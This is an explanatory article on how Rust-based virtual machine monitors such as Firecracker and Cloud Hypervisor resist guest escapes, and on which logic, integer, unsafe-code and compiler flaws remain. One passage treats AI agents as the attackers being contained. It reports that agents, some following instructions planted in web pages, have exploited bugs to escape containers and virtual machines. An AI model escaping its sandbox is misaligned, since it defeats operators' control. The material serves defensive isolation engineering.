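# Rust virtual machine monitors as a cheaper alternative to full proof: which escape flaws they remove and which remain

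## Virtual machines, memory corruption and the ways to prevent escape

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer. It has its own memory, disk and network card, and an operating system boots on it much as it would on a physical machine. The system inside is the guest, and the machine and operating system that run it are the host. Cloud companies use virtual machines to rent out one server to several customers who have no reason to trust each other, and security researchers use them to run code they expect to be hostile. Both uses depend on isolation, which means that a guest should not be able to reach the host or another guest, whatever it does. An escape is a failure of isolation that lets code in a guest read, write or run code on the host or in another guest.

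Virtual machines are isolated by software, and most of the flaws researchers have found in that software are memory errors, which C and C++ allow. Since the late 2010s, several companies have written new versions in Rust, whose compiler rejects most such errors. This takes far less work than proving the software correct but gives a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker is still an open question.

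### The layers of a virtual machine

*SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for AI coding agents, sorts isolation methods by where they place the boundary. Containers share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), so code in a container may be able to escape through any kernel flaw it can reach. Language runtimes such as WebAssembly place the boundary inside a single program. Virtual machines give each workload its own kernel.

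Virtualization on Linux has four layers. The processor is at the bottom and has a special mode that runs the guest's instructions directly on the chip at close to full speed. When the guest does something that requires the host's help, such as accessing a disk, the processor stops the guest and returns control to the host kernel. KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the kernel that manages this process. It is the hypervisor, the privileged layer that uses the processor's features to keep virtual machines apart.

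The third layer is the virtual machine monitor (or monitor), an ordinary process on the host that sets up the machine and emulates its devices. QEMU, written in C, is the old standard monitor, and Firecracker is a newer one written in Rust. According to *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, from the Linux kernel documentation, the monitor opens the file `/dev/kvm` and creates a virtual machine, which starts with no processors and no memory. The monitor then adds virtual processors and starts one with a call named `KVM_RUN`. It also supplies the memory. In the tutorial *KVM host in a few lines of code*, the monitor allocates 64 kilobytes as any program might and has KVM present that block to the guest as physical memory starting at address 0. The guest's entire RAM is therefore one region of the monitor's memory, in the same address space as the monitor's own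 data.

The guest is the top layer, with its own kernel and programs. For security purposes, one should assume the attacker controls all of it.

Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, calls it a wise decision to put the devices in a separate process. Apart from a few devices that handle interrupts, all the complicated code for virtual disks, networks and graphics can then run outside the kernel. When he wrote in 2021, the large majority of disclosed vulnerabilities in KVM-based systems were in QEMU and its devices. An attacker who takes over a monitor has escaped, but only into one process. QEMU's *Security* documentation tells operators to run that process as an unprivileged user, with access to little beyond what its guest already has. The attacker still gains the ability to make system calls to the host kernel, which the guest could not do. A flaw in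 KVM is worse, because nothing confines the kernel and an attacker who runs code there controls the whole host.

The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that an attacker's input can reach. For a guest, this means the emulated devices and the parts of KVM that respond to it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for isolation to hold. A microVM, a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, has a small attack surface, but its trusted computing base may still include the entire Linux kernel.

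### One disk request, step by step

Suppose a program in the guest reads 4,096 bytes from a file, and the guest's kernel works out that they begin at sector 2,048 of its disk, a sector being 512 bytes. The disk does not exist. Behind it there is usually a file on the host, and the guest reaches it through virtio, the standard by which guests exchange disk and network requests with a host through queues in shared memory. Under OASIS's *virtio v1.2*, the request goes like this:

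1. The guest's disk driver prepares three pieces of its own memory: a header (read, sector 2,048), an empty buffer of 4,096 bytes, and a single byte for the result.
2. It enters each piece in a descriptor table. A descriptor holds an address in guest memory, a length, some flags (one of them marks memory that the device may write to) and the number of the next descriptor in the chain.
3. It writes the number of the first descriptor into a list called the available ring and notifies the device. The notification reaches the monitor by way of KVM.
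4. The monitor follows the chain and translates each guest address into an address in its own memory. It reads 4,096 bytes from the disk file at position 2,048 × 512 = 1,048,576, copies them into the buffer, and sets the last byte to "success".
5. It records in another list, the used ring, that it has finished with this chain and wrote 4,097 bytes. Then it signals the guest.

The guest chose nearly every number in this exchange, and a hostile guest can choose badly on purpose.

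| Value the guest chooses | What the monitor must check | What can happen otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of the first or next descriptor | It is smaller than the size of the table | The monitor treats unrelated memory as a descriptor |
| The chain as a whole | It comes to an end | The monitor goes round in circles |
| Address and length of a buffer | The whole range lies in guest memory | The monitor reads or overwrites its own data |
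| Sector number | The request stays within the disk | The monitor touches host data that is not part of the disk |

The standard forbids all of this. For instance, a driver must not make a chain that loops or ask for data beyond the disk's capacity. But the driver is guest code, and an attacker who has rewritten it can break these rules, so the monitor has to check each one itself. The guest can also change the queue's memory at any time, so to be safe the monitor should copy each value out once, check the copy, and use only the copy. When the guest writes to its disk, the only thing the monitor can leave unchecked is the contents of the buffer, because it moves those bytes without interpreting them.

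The address check and the sector check look similar, but they protect against different kinds of flaw. A wrong address makes the monitor write to the wrong part of its own memory, whereas a wrong sector makes it perform a valid operation on the wrong data. If the virtual disk is one slice of a larger volume, for example, the guest could read somebody else's slice without any memory being corrupted. This is a logic flaw, in which the program does what its code says and still breaks isolation. A compiler cannot catch it unaided because it has no information about where the customer's disk is supposed to end.

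### Why a corrupting write is worth more than a crash

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only memory that is allocated, within bounds and still valid. Memory corruption is a write that breaks this rule, and it has two common forms.

The first is the out-of-bounds write. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that stores four identification numbers in an array with room for three. The valid positions are 0, 1 and 2, so the fourth number goes to position 3 and overwrites whatever follows the array in memory. A C program may well keep running without reporting an error.

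The second is use-after-free, which means using memory after releasing it. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, a program releases a block of memory after an error, then later passes the old address to a function that logs the error. By then, another part of the program may own the block. The mistake is hard to see in a large program, where the release and the later use can be thousands of lines apart and the error may only occur when two events happen in a particular order. MITRE's real cases include timers that kept running after the program had deleted the object they belonged to. Monitors are prone to this flaw because they keep track of many unfinished requests while the guest can reset a device at any time.

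The attacker often achieves only a crash, which ends the monitor process and the attacker's own virtual machine with it. If making the monitor abort requires administrator rights in the guest, QEMU's developers call the result "self inflicted" and do not treat it as a security flaw.

The monitor may keep running after a write corrupts its memory. Alongside its data, a program stores values that determine what it does next, such as the address it returns to when a function finishes. An attacker who can change one of these values may be able to make the monitor run code of the attacker's choosing, with all of the monitor's rights on the host. Even a misplaced read can help an attacker by revealing secrets.

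This is why it helps so much if a language stops the program at the moment of an out-of-bounds write. The bug remains, and an attacker can still trigger it, but the result is a crash instead of a possible escape. Most attackers would find one usable write more valuable than many crashes, but crashes can still do harm. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs, offered bounties for ways to crash another customer's sandbox as well as for escapes.

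### The inevitable-flaw argument and three replies

The case against relying on virtual machines is that large programs always contain flaws, some of the flaws in isolation software are exploitable, and a sufficiently capable attacker will find one, which is enough to escape.

For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy searched the CVE database, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, for common virtualization and sandboxing products. Every major product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years, and new ones were appearing at a rate that suggested many more would follow. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy enough for people to find, but they saw no reason to believe that any of these products could contain an intelligence greater than ours.

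The first half of this is hard to dispute. A common rule of thumb puts at least one fault in every few thousand lines of even well-engineered code, or hundreds in a million. The second half is an extrapolation. The search covered the products of 2017, before Firecracker's release, and the flaws regularly found in those products don't show what a search would find in a monitor that has a tenth of the devices or is written in a different language. "One is enough" is also too simple, because an attacker who has taken over a well-confined monitor will often need another flaw, in the host kernel, to get further.

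In 2017 the superhuman attacker was hypothetical. AI agents now constantly write and run code, much of which no person has read, and Vercel describes the microVM as the standard way to confine it. An agent may be following instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, or it may be misbehaving without any such instructions. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, cites cases in which agents have exploited misconfigurations and bugs to escape containers and virtual machines. Models can also search isolation software for flaws, so a monitor's developers can no longer count on obscure code going unread.

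There are three main replies to the argument, and each denies a different step of it.

One reply is to prove the software correct. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. If the specification rules out a kind of flaw, the program doesn't have it, so no attacker can exploit it, however clever. This is the only reply that answers the argument directly. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described and that the specification states the right requirements, and so far people have managed it mainly for small systems, such as the seL4 kernel.

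Another way to prevent escape is to expose less. A device that the monitor doesn't emulate has no flaws to exploit, and a smaller trusted computing base has less code that could contain them. Biggs, Lee and Heiser tried to measure the benefit for operating systems in *The jury is in*. They examined critical Linux vulnerabilities and judged that a design with a very small kernel would at least have limited the damage from almost all of them. The result deserves a little caution, because nobody had attacked the systems being judged and Heiser is one of the people behind seL4, but its direction is easy to believe. A monitor still has to emulate some devices, though, and the disk code that remains must get every check in the table right.

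The third reply is to write the software in a language that excludes a class of flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, announcing joint guidance with the National Security Agency in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), called memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for flaws of this class. Wilhelm judged that Rust prevents the large majority of the bugs found in monitors written in C, but leaves room for other kinds of bug and for incorrect use of KVM. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that languages like Rust help but do not solve the problem completely. Nobody in this debate seems to dispute that, but they disagree about how much the remaining flaws matter.

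Writing a virtual machine monitor in Rust takes less work than fully proving one correct. The compiler checks Rust's rules every time a programmer builds the program, and nobody has to write a specification or repair a proof after each change. However, someone must first write the monitor in Rust, which is a lot of work to take on if a working C version already exists, and some of the checks happen while the program runs and slow it slightly.

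Rust offers only partial protection. It addresses memory safety but not logic flaws, such as accessing the wrong disk sector. Its guarantee is also conditional, because programmers can mark blocks of code as unsafe and take responsibility for some of the rules themselves, and a monitor that handles raw guest memory needs such blocks. The guarantee covers only the code written in Rust. A Rust monitor still relies on KVM, which is written in C, inside a Linux kernel that is also mostly C, on a processor with flaws of its own. Monitors also tend to combine defences. Firecracker is small as well as written in Rust, so if it has a good record, that can't be attributed to the language alone.

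## What Rust's rules guarantee, and under what conditions

Rust's compiler enforces memory safety by rejecting programs that break certain rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, and by adding checks to the finished program for mistakes it can't detect in advance. According to *Exploit Mitigations*, a chapter of the Rust compiler's documentation, this guarantee comes from ownership, borrowing and slices (views of a stretch of memory that include its length).

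### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, for instance when a function finishes, the program releases the value's memory. A programmer can transfer the value to another variable or function, after which the compiler rejects any use of the old name. In C, the programmer has to release each block exactly once and never use it afterwards. Rust's ownership rule prevents double frees, where two parts of a program release the same block, and one kind of use-after-free, where code keeps using a block it has given away.

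Handing over ownership for every small access would be clumsy, so Rust also lets code borrow a value by taking a reference to it. The stretch of the program during which a reference is valid is its lifetime, and the compiler checks that no reference outlives the value it points to. This excludes the other common kind of use-after-free, where the owner releases the memory while somebody else still holds its address. Suppose a guest resets its virtual disk while a request is still in progress:

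```rust
let buffer = vec![0u8; 4096];   // the device owns a buffer
let request = &buffer[..];      // an unfinished request borrows it
drop(buffer);                   // the guest resets the device
finish(request);                // the request completes
```

The equivalent C program compiles, and its last line uses freed memory. Rust's compiler rejects the program at the third line because `request` still borrows the buffer.

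Rust also restricts aliasing, which means having several references to the same value. At any moment, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rules with three short C programs. One writes to a buffer after freeing it. Another shares a buffer between two threads, and one thread may free it while the other is writing. The third copies eight bytes between overlapping parts of an array, using a function that doesn't support overlap, then compares the possibly garbled result with a key before granting administrator rights. The compiler rejects the Rust versions of all three. Every access in the third program is in bounds, so the aliasing rule catches some mistakes that a pure memory-safety check would miss.

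Real monitors can't always satisfy the compiler this neatly, because a request may outlive the function that started it. One solution is reference counting, which releases a buffer only when its last user has finished. Another is to keep requests in a table and refer to them by position. Both keep the memory valid, but if a new request has taken an old one's position, the monitor may complete the wrong request. What would have been a use-after-free is then a logic flaw, which is usually much less useful to an attacker, who can confuse one request with another but can't overwrite arbitrary memory.

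### An index of 300 in a table of 256

The compiler can't know which numbers a guest will send. Suppose a device has a table of 256 one-byte settings, and the guest changes one by sending its position and a new value. In C, the handler might look like this:

```c
uint8_t table[256];

void set_entry(uint16_t index, uint8_t value) {
    table[index] = value;
}
```

The valid positions are 0 to 255. If the guest sends 300, C does no check, and the function may write 45 bytes past the last valid entry and corrupt whatever the monitor stores there. The safe Rust version has almost the same line in the middle:

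```rust
fn set_entry(table: &mut [u8; 256], index: u16, value: u8) {
    table[usize::from(index)] = value;
}
```

Here the compiler inserts a comparison before the write. Since 300 is not less than 256, the program panics, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error that indicates a bug. Paaßen and Davi (2026) explain in *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* that an attacker can't exploit the overflow because execution stops at that point. If each virtual machine has its own monitor process, the guest can at most stop its own monitor and virtual machine. If a single process served several guests, the panic could stop the others too.

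Careful device code avoids the panic by calling `get_mut`, which returns either the entry or a value meaning there is none. The compiler requires the programmer to handle both cases before using the entry, so the monitor can reject the request and keep running. `get_unchecked_mut` skips the bounds check to save time, and the compiler allows it only in unsafe code. With an index of 300, it is as dangerous as the C version.

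### Unsafe code and the RustBelt theorem

The rules forbid some reasonable programs. Paaßen and Davi's example is the mutex, a lock that lets several threads take turns changing a shared value. A mutex has to change the value through a reference that many threads hold, which the aliasing rule prohibits, so its implementation needs unsafe Rust. Unsafe code can follow raw pointers, which the compiler doesn't track, and call functions written in C. The standard library contains many unsafe blocks inside functions that safe code may call, so even a program with no unsafe blocks of its own runs a lot of unsafe code.

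A library that contains unsafe code is sound if no safe code using it can break memory safety. A growable array, for example, holds a pointer to its memory and a length, and it compares an index with the length before reading an entry. If a line in the library sets the length to 1,000 when the array holds 10 entries, index 500 passes the check and the unsafe code reads far outside the array. That line may itself be safe Rust, so a reviewer checking soundness has to read all the code that can change the length, including code outside the `unsafe` blocks.

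Jung, Jourdan, Krebbers and Dreyer formalized this requirement in *RustBelt* (2018). They modeled a simplified version of Rust in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and defined each type by the conditions its valid values meet. Each library with unsafe code must then be proved to have public functions that, given valid inputs, return valid results and never access memory illegally or let two threads conflict over it. They proved that a program in safe Rust is memory-safe if every library it uses that contains unsafe code meets this obligation. They also proved that several important standard types meet it, including the mutex and reference-counted pointers.

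Someone can prove a Rust library sound once, and the result holds for every safe program that uses it. This is the best theoretical argument for Rust as a less laborious alternative to full verification.

But the theorem covers a model of Rust that omits traits, the interfaces through which a library can call code that its user supplies, and unwinding, the clean-up that normally follows a panic. The theorem also holds only if its condition on unsafe code is met. Bae, Kim and colleagues point out in *RUDRA* that a single bug in any unsafe code breaks the safety guarantee of the whole program. This is logically correct but overstates the practical risk, because a guest can escape through such a bug only if it can make the monitor call the faulty function in the way that triggers the bug, and only if the resulting corruption is useful.

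### The aliasing rules for unsafe code

Unsafe code must follow the aliasing rule even where the compiler can't enforce it, because the compiler relies on the rule when it optimises. Yu and colleagues show how this goes wrong in a program of about a dozen lines. A function receives an ordinary owner of a byte and a raw pointer to the same byte. It confirms that the byte is 0, writes 42 through the raw pointer, and frees the memory if the byte is not 42. If the code ran exactly as written, the function would never free the memory. But the compiler assumes that nothing else can change an owned value, so it treats the byte as still 0 and frees the memory. The owner then frees it again. The double free disappears when optimisation is turned off, so a test of the unoptimised program would not detect it.

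Programmers who write unsafe code therefore need an exact definition of what counts as a violation. Villani, Hostert, Dreyer and Jung proposed one in *Tree Borrows* (2025). Their model arranges the pointers to a piece of memory in a tree, where each new pointer is a child of the one it came from, and a write through one branch can make pointers on other branches unusable. On the tests of the 30,000 most widely used Rust libraries, the model rejected 54% fewer cases than its predecessor, Stacked Borrows. They also proved that it still permits most of the optimisations that Stacked Borrows allowed. Programmers still have to follow the rules themselves, though the newer model makes this easier.

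This matters in practice for monitors because a guest can change its own memory at any time. A monitor that holds an ordinary Rust reference to that memory has already made one of the compiler's assumptions false.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if every library were sound, a Rust monitor could fail in other ways.

| Left out of the guarantee | How it could appear in a monitor |
| --- | --- |
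| Crashes | Bad input causes a panic, and the virtual machine stops |
| Leaks | Each device reset leaves a buffer behind until the host runs short of memory |
| Wrong logic | The monitor reads a sector that belongs to another customer |
| Integer errors | A sum wraps round to a small number and passes a size check |
| Timing channels | The time a reply takes reveals something about a secret |
| Foreign code | A C library that the monitor calls corrupts memory |
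| Compiler faults | The compiler accepts a program it should have rejected |

Rust deliberately treats memory leaks as safe, because memory that is never freed can't cause a use-after-free error. An information leak can also be safe in this sense. If a monitor reuses a buffer without clearing it and sends the old contents to a guest, every memory access is valid.

Rust's guarantee covers only some of the four checks on a disk request described in the previous section. A monitor accesses guest memory through a library that contains unsafe code. If the library is sound, it refuses any address outside guest memory, which covers the buffer's address and length. It does not catch a looping chain or a sector beyond the end of the disk. It catches a bad descriptor number only if the unrelated memory that the monitor would read as a descriptor lies outside guest memory.

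A project that rewrote the standard Unix command-line tools in Rust provides good evidence about logic errors. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* that a professional audit of the project led to 44 CVEs, none of them a memory-safety bug. Rust seems to have prevented the bugs it was meant to prevent, but many other vulnerabilities remained. According to the Rust consultancy corrode, the largest group was races over file paths. In these, the program checks a path and then acts on it in a separate system call, and in between an attacker replaces part of the path with a link to somewhere else. Ubuntu kept the old C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in its 26.04 release for this reason. Monitors face a similar race whenever they check a value in a shared queue and then read it again.

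Integer errors deserve more attention than they usually get, because they can defeat checks that look correct. Paaßen and Davi note that Rust detects overflow by default in debug builds but not in release builds, the ones that people actually deploy. Suppose a monitor adds a starting position of 4,294,967,290 to a length of 10, using 32-bit numbers. The largest value that fits is 4,294,967,295, so the sum wraps round to 4. A check that the request ends before position 256 then passes. What happens next depends on where the numbers go:

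- If safe code uses them to select part of a table, Rust makes its own comparison and panics.
- If they describe a place on the disk, the monitor may read the wrong data without any memory error.
- If unsafe code uses them as a memory offset, it may corrupt memory.

The last case occurs in practice. Openwall (2026) published an AI-assisted scan of Rust projects whose confirmed findings included integer truncation (cutting a number down to fit a smaller type) that reached unsafe code, as well as panics, inputs that caused extreme slowness, and logic bugs. Developers can turn on overflow checks in release builds with a single compiler setting, or use arithmetic functions that always check. For a monitor, the added safety seems well worth the overhead.

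Foreign code is harder to avoid. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* reports that most uses of unsafe are calls into code written in other languages, and Miri, the standard testing tool for unsafe Rust, can't follow execution into C. For *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) combined Miri with an interpreter for the C code and ran libraries that mix Rust and C. They found 46 instances of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries, including three in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day. "Undefined behaviour" means an operation after which the compiler guarantees nothing about the program, and memory corruption is one possible result. The study sampled only libraries that call foreign code, so its figures don't give a rate for Rust in general.

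In December 2026 Anthropic published work in which its model Claude tried to prove that safe Rust is type-safe and instead found several dozen compiler faults. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them, a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory and that the compiler had accepted for more than seven years. About 178 similar issues remain open. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) covers an even older fault, which the Rust project considers hard to trigger by accident because exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code.

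A guest sends data to the monitor but doesn't write any of its source code, so it can't submit a strange five-line program for the monitor's compiler to accept. The more realistic danger is a hostile contributor who hides such code in a library the monitor uses, where a reviewer would see no unsafe block.

### How often libraries break the condition

RustSec, the Rust community's database of security advisories, gives a rough idea of how often unsafe code causes memory errors. Paaßen and Davi count over 900 entries, at least 230 of them about memory-safety bugs in unsafe code. They also cite two studies in which every memory-safety vulnerability required unsafe code. These findings are consistent with RustBelt, since memory errors occur where its condition allows them, apart from rare compiler faults.

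The 230 are hard to interpret because people register a vulnerability in Rust when safe code could misuse a library, whether or not any program does. The Rust developer without.boats objects to this practice in *What constitutes a vulnerability?*, citing a standard function that repeats a piece of text. For several versions, the function didn't guard properly against integer overflow, so a caller who asked for enough repeats could corrupt memory. C's basic copying function will also corrupt memory if given the wrong length, but people file the CVE against the program that passed the wrong length, not against the function. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, likewise warns that comparing raw totals is misleading because the two communities treat potential memory-safety vulnerabilities differently.

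The count can also err in the other direction, because it depends on how hard people look. In 2021, Bae, Kim and colleagues used their tool Rudra to scan the whole public registry of Rust packages and found 264 new memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. The resulting advisories made up about half of all the memory-safety bugs reported to RustSec since 2016. So the RustSec figures show that unsound libraries are common enough to worry about, but they are weak evidence of how likely a particular monitor is to contain one.

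The standard library is a stricter test, because experts write it, its code gets more review than most, and almost every Rust program depends on it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, November 2026) reports several memory-safety bugs that the lab found in `std` and in `core`, the smaller library beneath it. Bae led the earlier work on Rudra and now works at FORGE Lab, a Microsoft research group. Some of the bugs could let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour.

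The lab used Hyenas, a research version of a Microsoft system code-named MDASH. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), MDASH first indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. AI agents then examine promising sections and propose flaws with supporting evidence, and a second group of agents argues for and against each proposal. This debate matters because AI tools produce many plausible reports of bugs that don't exist. The Rust Foundation has hired an engineer to help the community with the wave of AI-generated reports (*My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence*, Rust Foundation).

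In a companion post, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (2026), Bae sorts the faults into three patterns of misplaced trust:

- **Trusting code not to panic.** A library function may leave its data half-changed while it calls code supplied by the user. If that code panics, the clean-up runs on the half-changed data and may, for example, release the same item twice.
- **Trusting user-provided implementations to be correct.** A library may ask the user's code how long something is and reserve memory accordingly. Safe code is allowed to give a wrong answer, so the library has to stay memory-safe even when it does. An older bug in the standard function for joining strings had this form, because a string could change after the function had measured it.
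- **Trusting the underlying system.** Unsafe code may rely on the operating system to behave as documented, for instance by never reporting that it read more bytes than the buffer can hold.

Rudra's bug patterns, as Georgia Tech lists them, already included panic safety and broken assumptions about code that a caller supplies. These two patterns involve unwinding and traits, which the 2018 RustBelt model omitted. Bae thinks they are still difficult to get right, and that automated tools could now find bugs at the boundary with the operating system. He nonetheless thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping.

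In most cases, a hostile guest probably couldn't do much with faults like these. A guest can sometimes cause a panic, but if the developers build the monitor to abort when it panics, no clean-up runs and faults that depend on clean-up can't occur. A guest can't supply faulty Rust code, so the monitor's own programmers would have to write the misbehaving implementation that some of these faults require. A guest also influences some of what the host's operating system reports, such as how much data is waiting, but it doesn't normally control whether those reports are accurate. The faults are better evidence about the theorem's condition than about escapes, because they show that some unsafe code did not meet its obligation even in the most carefully reviewed Rust library.

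The obvious remedy is to prove that the library meets it. The Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services launched a public contest to do this in November 2024, but *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) puts the task at about 34,000 functions, in a codebase that has a new release every six weeks. The contest aims to rule out undefined behaviour, so even a complete set of proofs would not remove a monitor's logic flaws.

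## How Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and other Rust monitors are built

A Rust monitor relies on unsafe code in the standard library and adds its own to map memory, call the kernel and share data with a guest that may be hostile. Developers can limit the damage from a mistake in this code by emulating few devices and confining the monitor process. Firecracker does both more than most monitors, while Cloud Hypervisor is somewhat larger because it offers more features.

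### Firecracker's origin and its devices

Amazon Web Services built Firecracker to fit more customers onto each server. In 2014 it launched Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. Each customer had separate virtual machines, and containers isolated that customer's programs from each other. This limited how tightly Amazon could pack its servers, as Agache, Brooker and colleagues explain in *Firecracker* (2020). A server with a terabyte of memory has room for about 8,000 programs of 128 megabytes each, but QEMU added 131 megabytes of overhead per virtual machine, so the overhead for 8,000 machines would fill the server before any customer's program started. Firecracker's overhead was about 3 megabytes per machine, or 24 gigabytes for all 8,000.

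Firecracker's developers began with a branch of crosvm, the Rust monitor that Google had made for ChromeOS, and removed more than half of the code. According to their conference slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, the result had 96% fewer lines than QEMU. It had about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than a million lines for QEMU and KVM together. Comparing line counts exaggerates the difference in attack surface, because QEMU's total includes code for more processors and devices than any single virtual machine uses. Their paper's claim that QEMU and KVM need up to 270 different system calls is doubtful, because the number may come from a separate mode in which QEMU runs individual programs built for other processors.

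Amazon released Firecracker in November 2018, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). An early version of Firecracker's FAQ lists four emulated devices: a virtio disk, a virtio network card, a serial console, and a one-button keyboard that only stops the machine. A later version lists six, adding a memory balloon, which lets the host reclaim memory from the guest, and vsock, a direct connection between guest and host.

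Firecracker's device list has kept growing. The 2020 slides listed the lack of PCI, the standard bus through which a computer finds its devices, as one of the simplifications. In 2025, Firecracker 1.13.0 added PCI as an option. Version 1.14.0 added persistent-memory devices and the ability to plug in memory while the guest runs. Version 1.16.0, in June 2026, added a preview of plugging in disks and network cards while the guest runs. Firecracker now has at least ten devices, counting a random-number device and a machine identifier that also appear in the 1.16.0 notes.

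New features can reintroduce problems developers had already solved. Virtio requires a guest to set up each device in a fixed order. Firecracker's older transport, the code that connects virtio devices to the guest, enforced that order, but its PCI transport did not fully enforce it until version 1.16.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747 Detail* describes an out-of-bounds write in the PCI transport that affects versions starting with 1.13.0.

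### Threads, filter and jailer

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. One thread in it takes commands from the operator, a main thread does most of the device work, and each virtual processor has a thread that calls `KVM_RUN`. In the disk request described earlier, the guest runs on a virtual-processor thread. The guest's notification wakes the main thread, which follows the descriptor chain and reads the file.

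Firecracker also uses seccomp, a Linux feature, to restrict its own access to the host kernel. According to Firecracker's documentation, each kind of thread has a filter that lists the system calls the thread may make and limits some of their parameters. The main and virtual-processor threads load their filters just before the guest's code starts, and the command thread loads its filter before it accepts any commands. A forbidden call ends the process. Debug builds have no default filters, and an operator can turn filtering off, though the documentation warns against doing so in production.

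*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined a running Firecracker process and found the system-call filter on all five of its threads. The filter allowed 55 of the several hundred system calls that Linux offers. The process used only 13 of those 55 while the guest ran a trivial command and a small Python data-analysis program 100 times each. The rest presumably cover start-up, error handling and less common operations.

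The jailer is a separate program that starts Firecracker inside a restricted environment. According to Firecracker's description, it works as follows:

1. It checks the paths and the virtual machine's identifier, then closes any files it inherited, apart from standard input, output and error.
2. It creates a directory for this one virtual machine and copies the Firecracker program into it.
3. It places itself in control groups, a kernel feature that can limit the use of processors and memory.
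4. It makes the new directory the root of its file system, so that the rest of the host's files are no longer visible.
5. It creates two device files inside the directory, one for KVM and one for the network, and gives ownership of them to an unprivileged user.
6. If the operator has asked for it, it joins a separate network namespace, which has its own network interfaces, or starts a process namespace, from which the host's other processes are invisible.
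7. It switches to the unprivileged user and starts Firecracker.

The operator has to put the disk image and guest kernel into the directory, since Firecracker can't open anything outside it. The operator should also choose a different user for each virtual machine, because the kernel's permission checks don't separate monitors that share one. The jailer runs as root until its last step, so flaws in it can be serious, and one published flaw is in the jailer.

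An attacker who took over a jailed Firecracker process would have its open disk file, its network interface, its access to KVM and the system calls it is allowed to make, but not the host's other files or administrator rights. KVM is part of the trusted computing base, even though the Linux community develops it. An analysis on HackerNoon counts it as outside Firecracker for that reason, which is a fair way to assign responsibility.

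### What Cloud Hypervisor adds

In a comment on LWN's *The Firecracker virtual machine monitor* (2019), a Firecracker developer said the project could try designs that weren't possible before because it assumes the monitor will never have to run Windows, pass a physical PCI device to a guest or keep a guest alive for more than a day. Cloud Hypervisor is also a Rust monitor that runs on KVM, but it makes none of these assumptions. Its developers want it to serve general cloud workloads, including long-lived ones.

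| Feature | What it adds to the attack surface |
| --- | --- |
| Plugging in processors, memory and devices | Code that changes the machine while requests are in progress |
| Windows guests | More of the hardware and firmware interfaces of an ordinary PC |
| Device pass-through | A physical device, its firmware and the code that assigns it to the guest |
| Several disk formats | Code that interprets the internal tables of a disk image |
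| Devices in separate processes (vhost-user) | More processes that share guest memory, and a protocol between them |

The disk format considerably changes what the monitor has to do. On a plain disk file, sector 2,048 always starts at byte 1,048,576. A QCOW2 image stores data in clusters, typically of 65,536 bytes, and uses tables to record where each cluster lies. To find the same sector, the monitor has to look up cluster 16 in those tables, and a wrong entry can send it to the wrong part of the file. An image can also name a second file to supply any data it doesn't contain. If a customer supplied the image, the monitor has to check whether it may open that second file, and a mistake in that check would be a logic flaw.

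With device pass-through, the guest's driver controls a real device, such as a graphics card, which reads and writes memory without going through the monitor. A unit called the IOMMU has to restrict the device to that guest's memory. The monitor sets up this restriction and the processor and kernel enforce it, but the Rust compiler can't check either the setup or the enforcement.

Demand for speed also adds difficult code. In Amazon's 2020 tests, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each handled about 13,000 small disk operations a second on hardware capable of over 340,000. Cloud Hypervisor 0.11.0 made io_uring the default for disks on hosts that supported it. This Linux interface lets a program queue many requests in memory it shares with the kernel. It is much faster, but the monitor then has to keep track of buffers that the kernel is still using.

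Cloud Hypervisor also filters system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found filters on 32 of its 33 threads, all except the one that had read the command line. The filtered threads did the security-critical work, so this is much better than having no filter, but the unfiltered thread isn't completely separate from them because all the threads share the same memory. In the same tests, Cloud Hypervisor made only 5 to 8 different system calls, fewer than Firecracker. The lower count doesn't make it less exposed, because a program that uses io_uring can request several kinds of operation through one system call, so a short list of calls may represent a lot of kernel code.

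### crosvm and OpenVMM

crosvm divides the monitor itself. Chromium's *crosvm* documentation explains that each virtual device can run in its own sandboxed process with restricted access to the system. An attacker who took over the disk device would then hold the disk's process, without automatically controlling the network card or the process that runs the virtual processors. Firecracker's devices share a process, so a memory error in any of them endangers the rest. The price of crosvm's design is more processes and more communication between them. Google built crosvm to run Linux and Android programs on ChromeOS, where fitting thousands of guests onto one server was not the aim. Android now uses it too.

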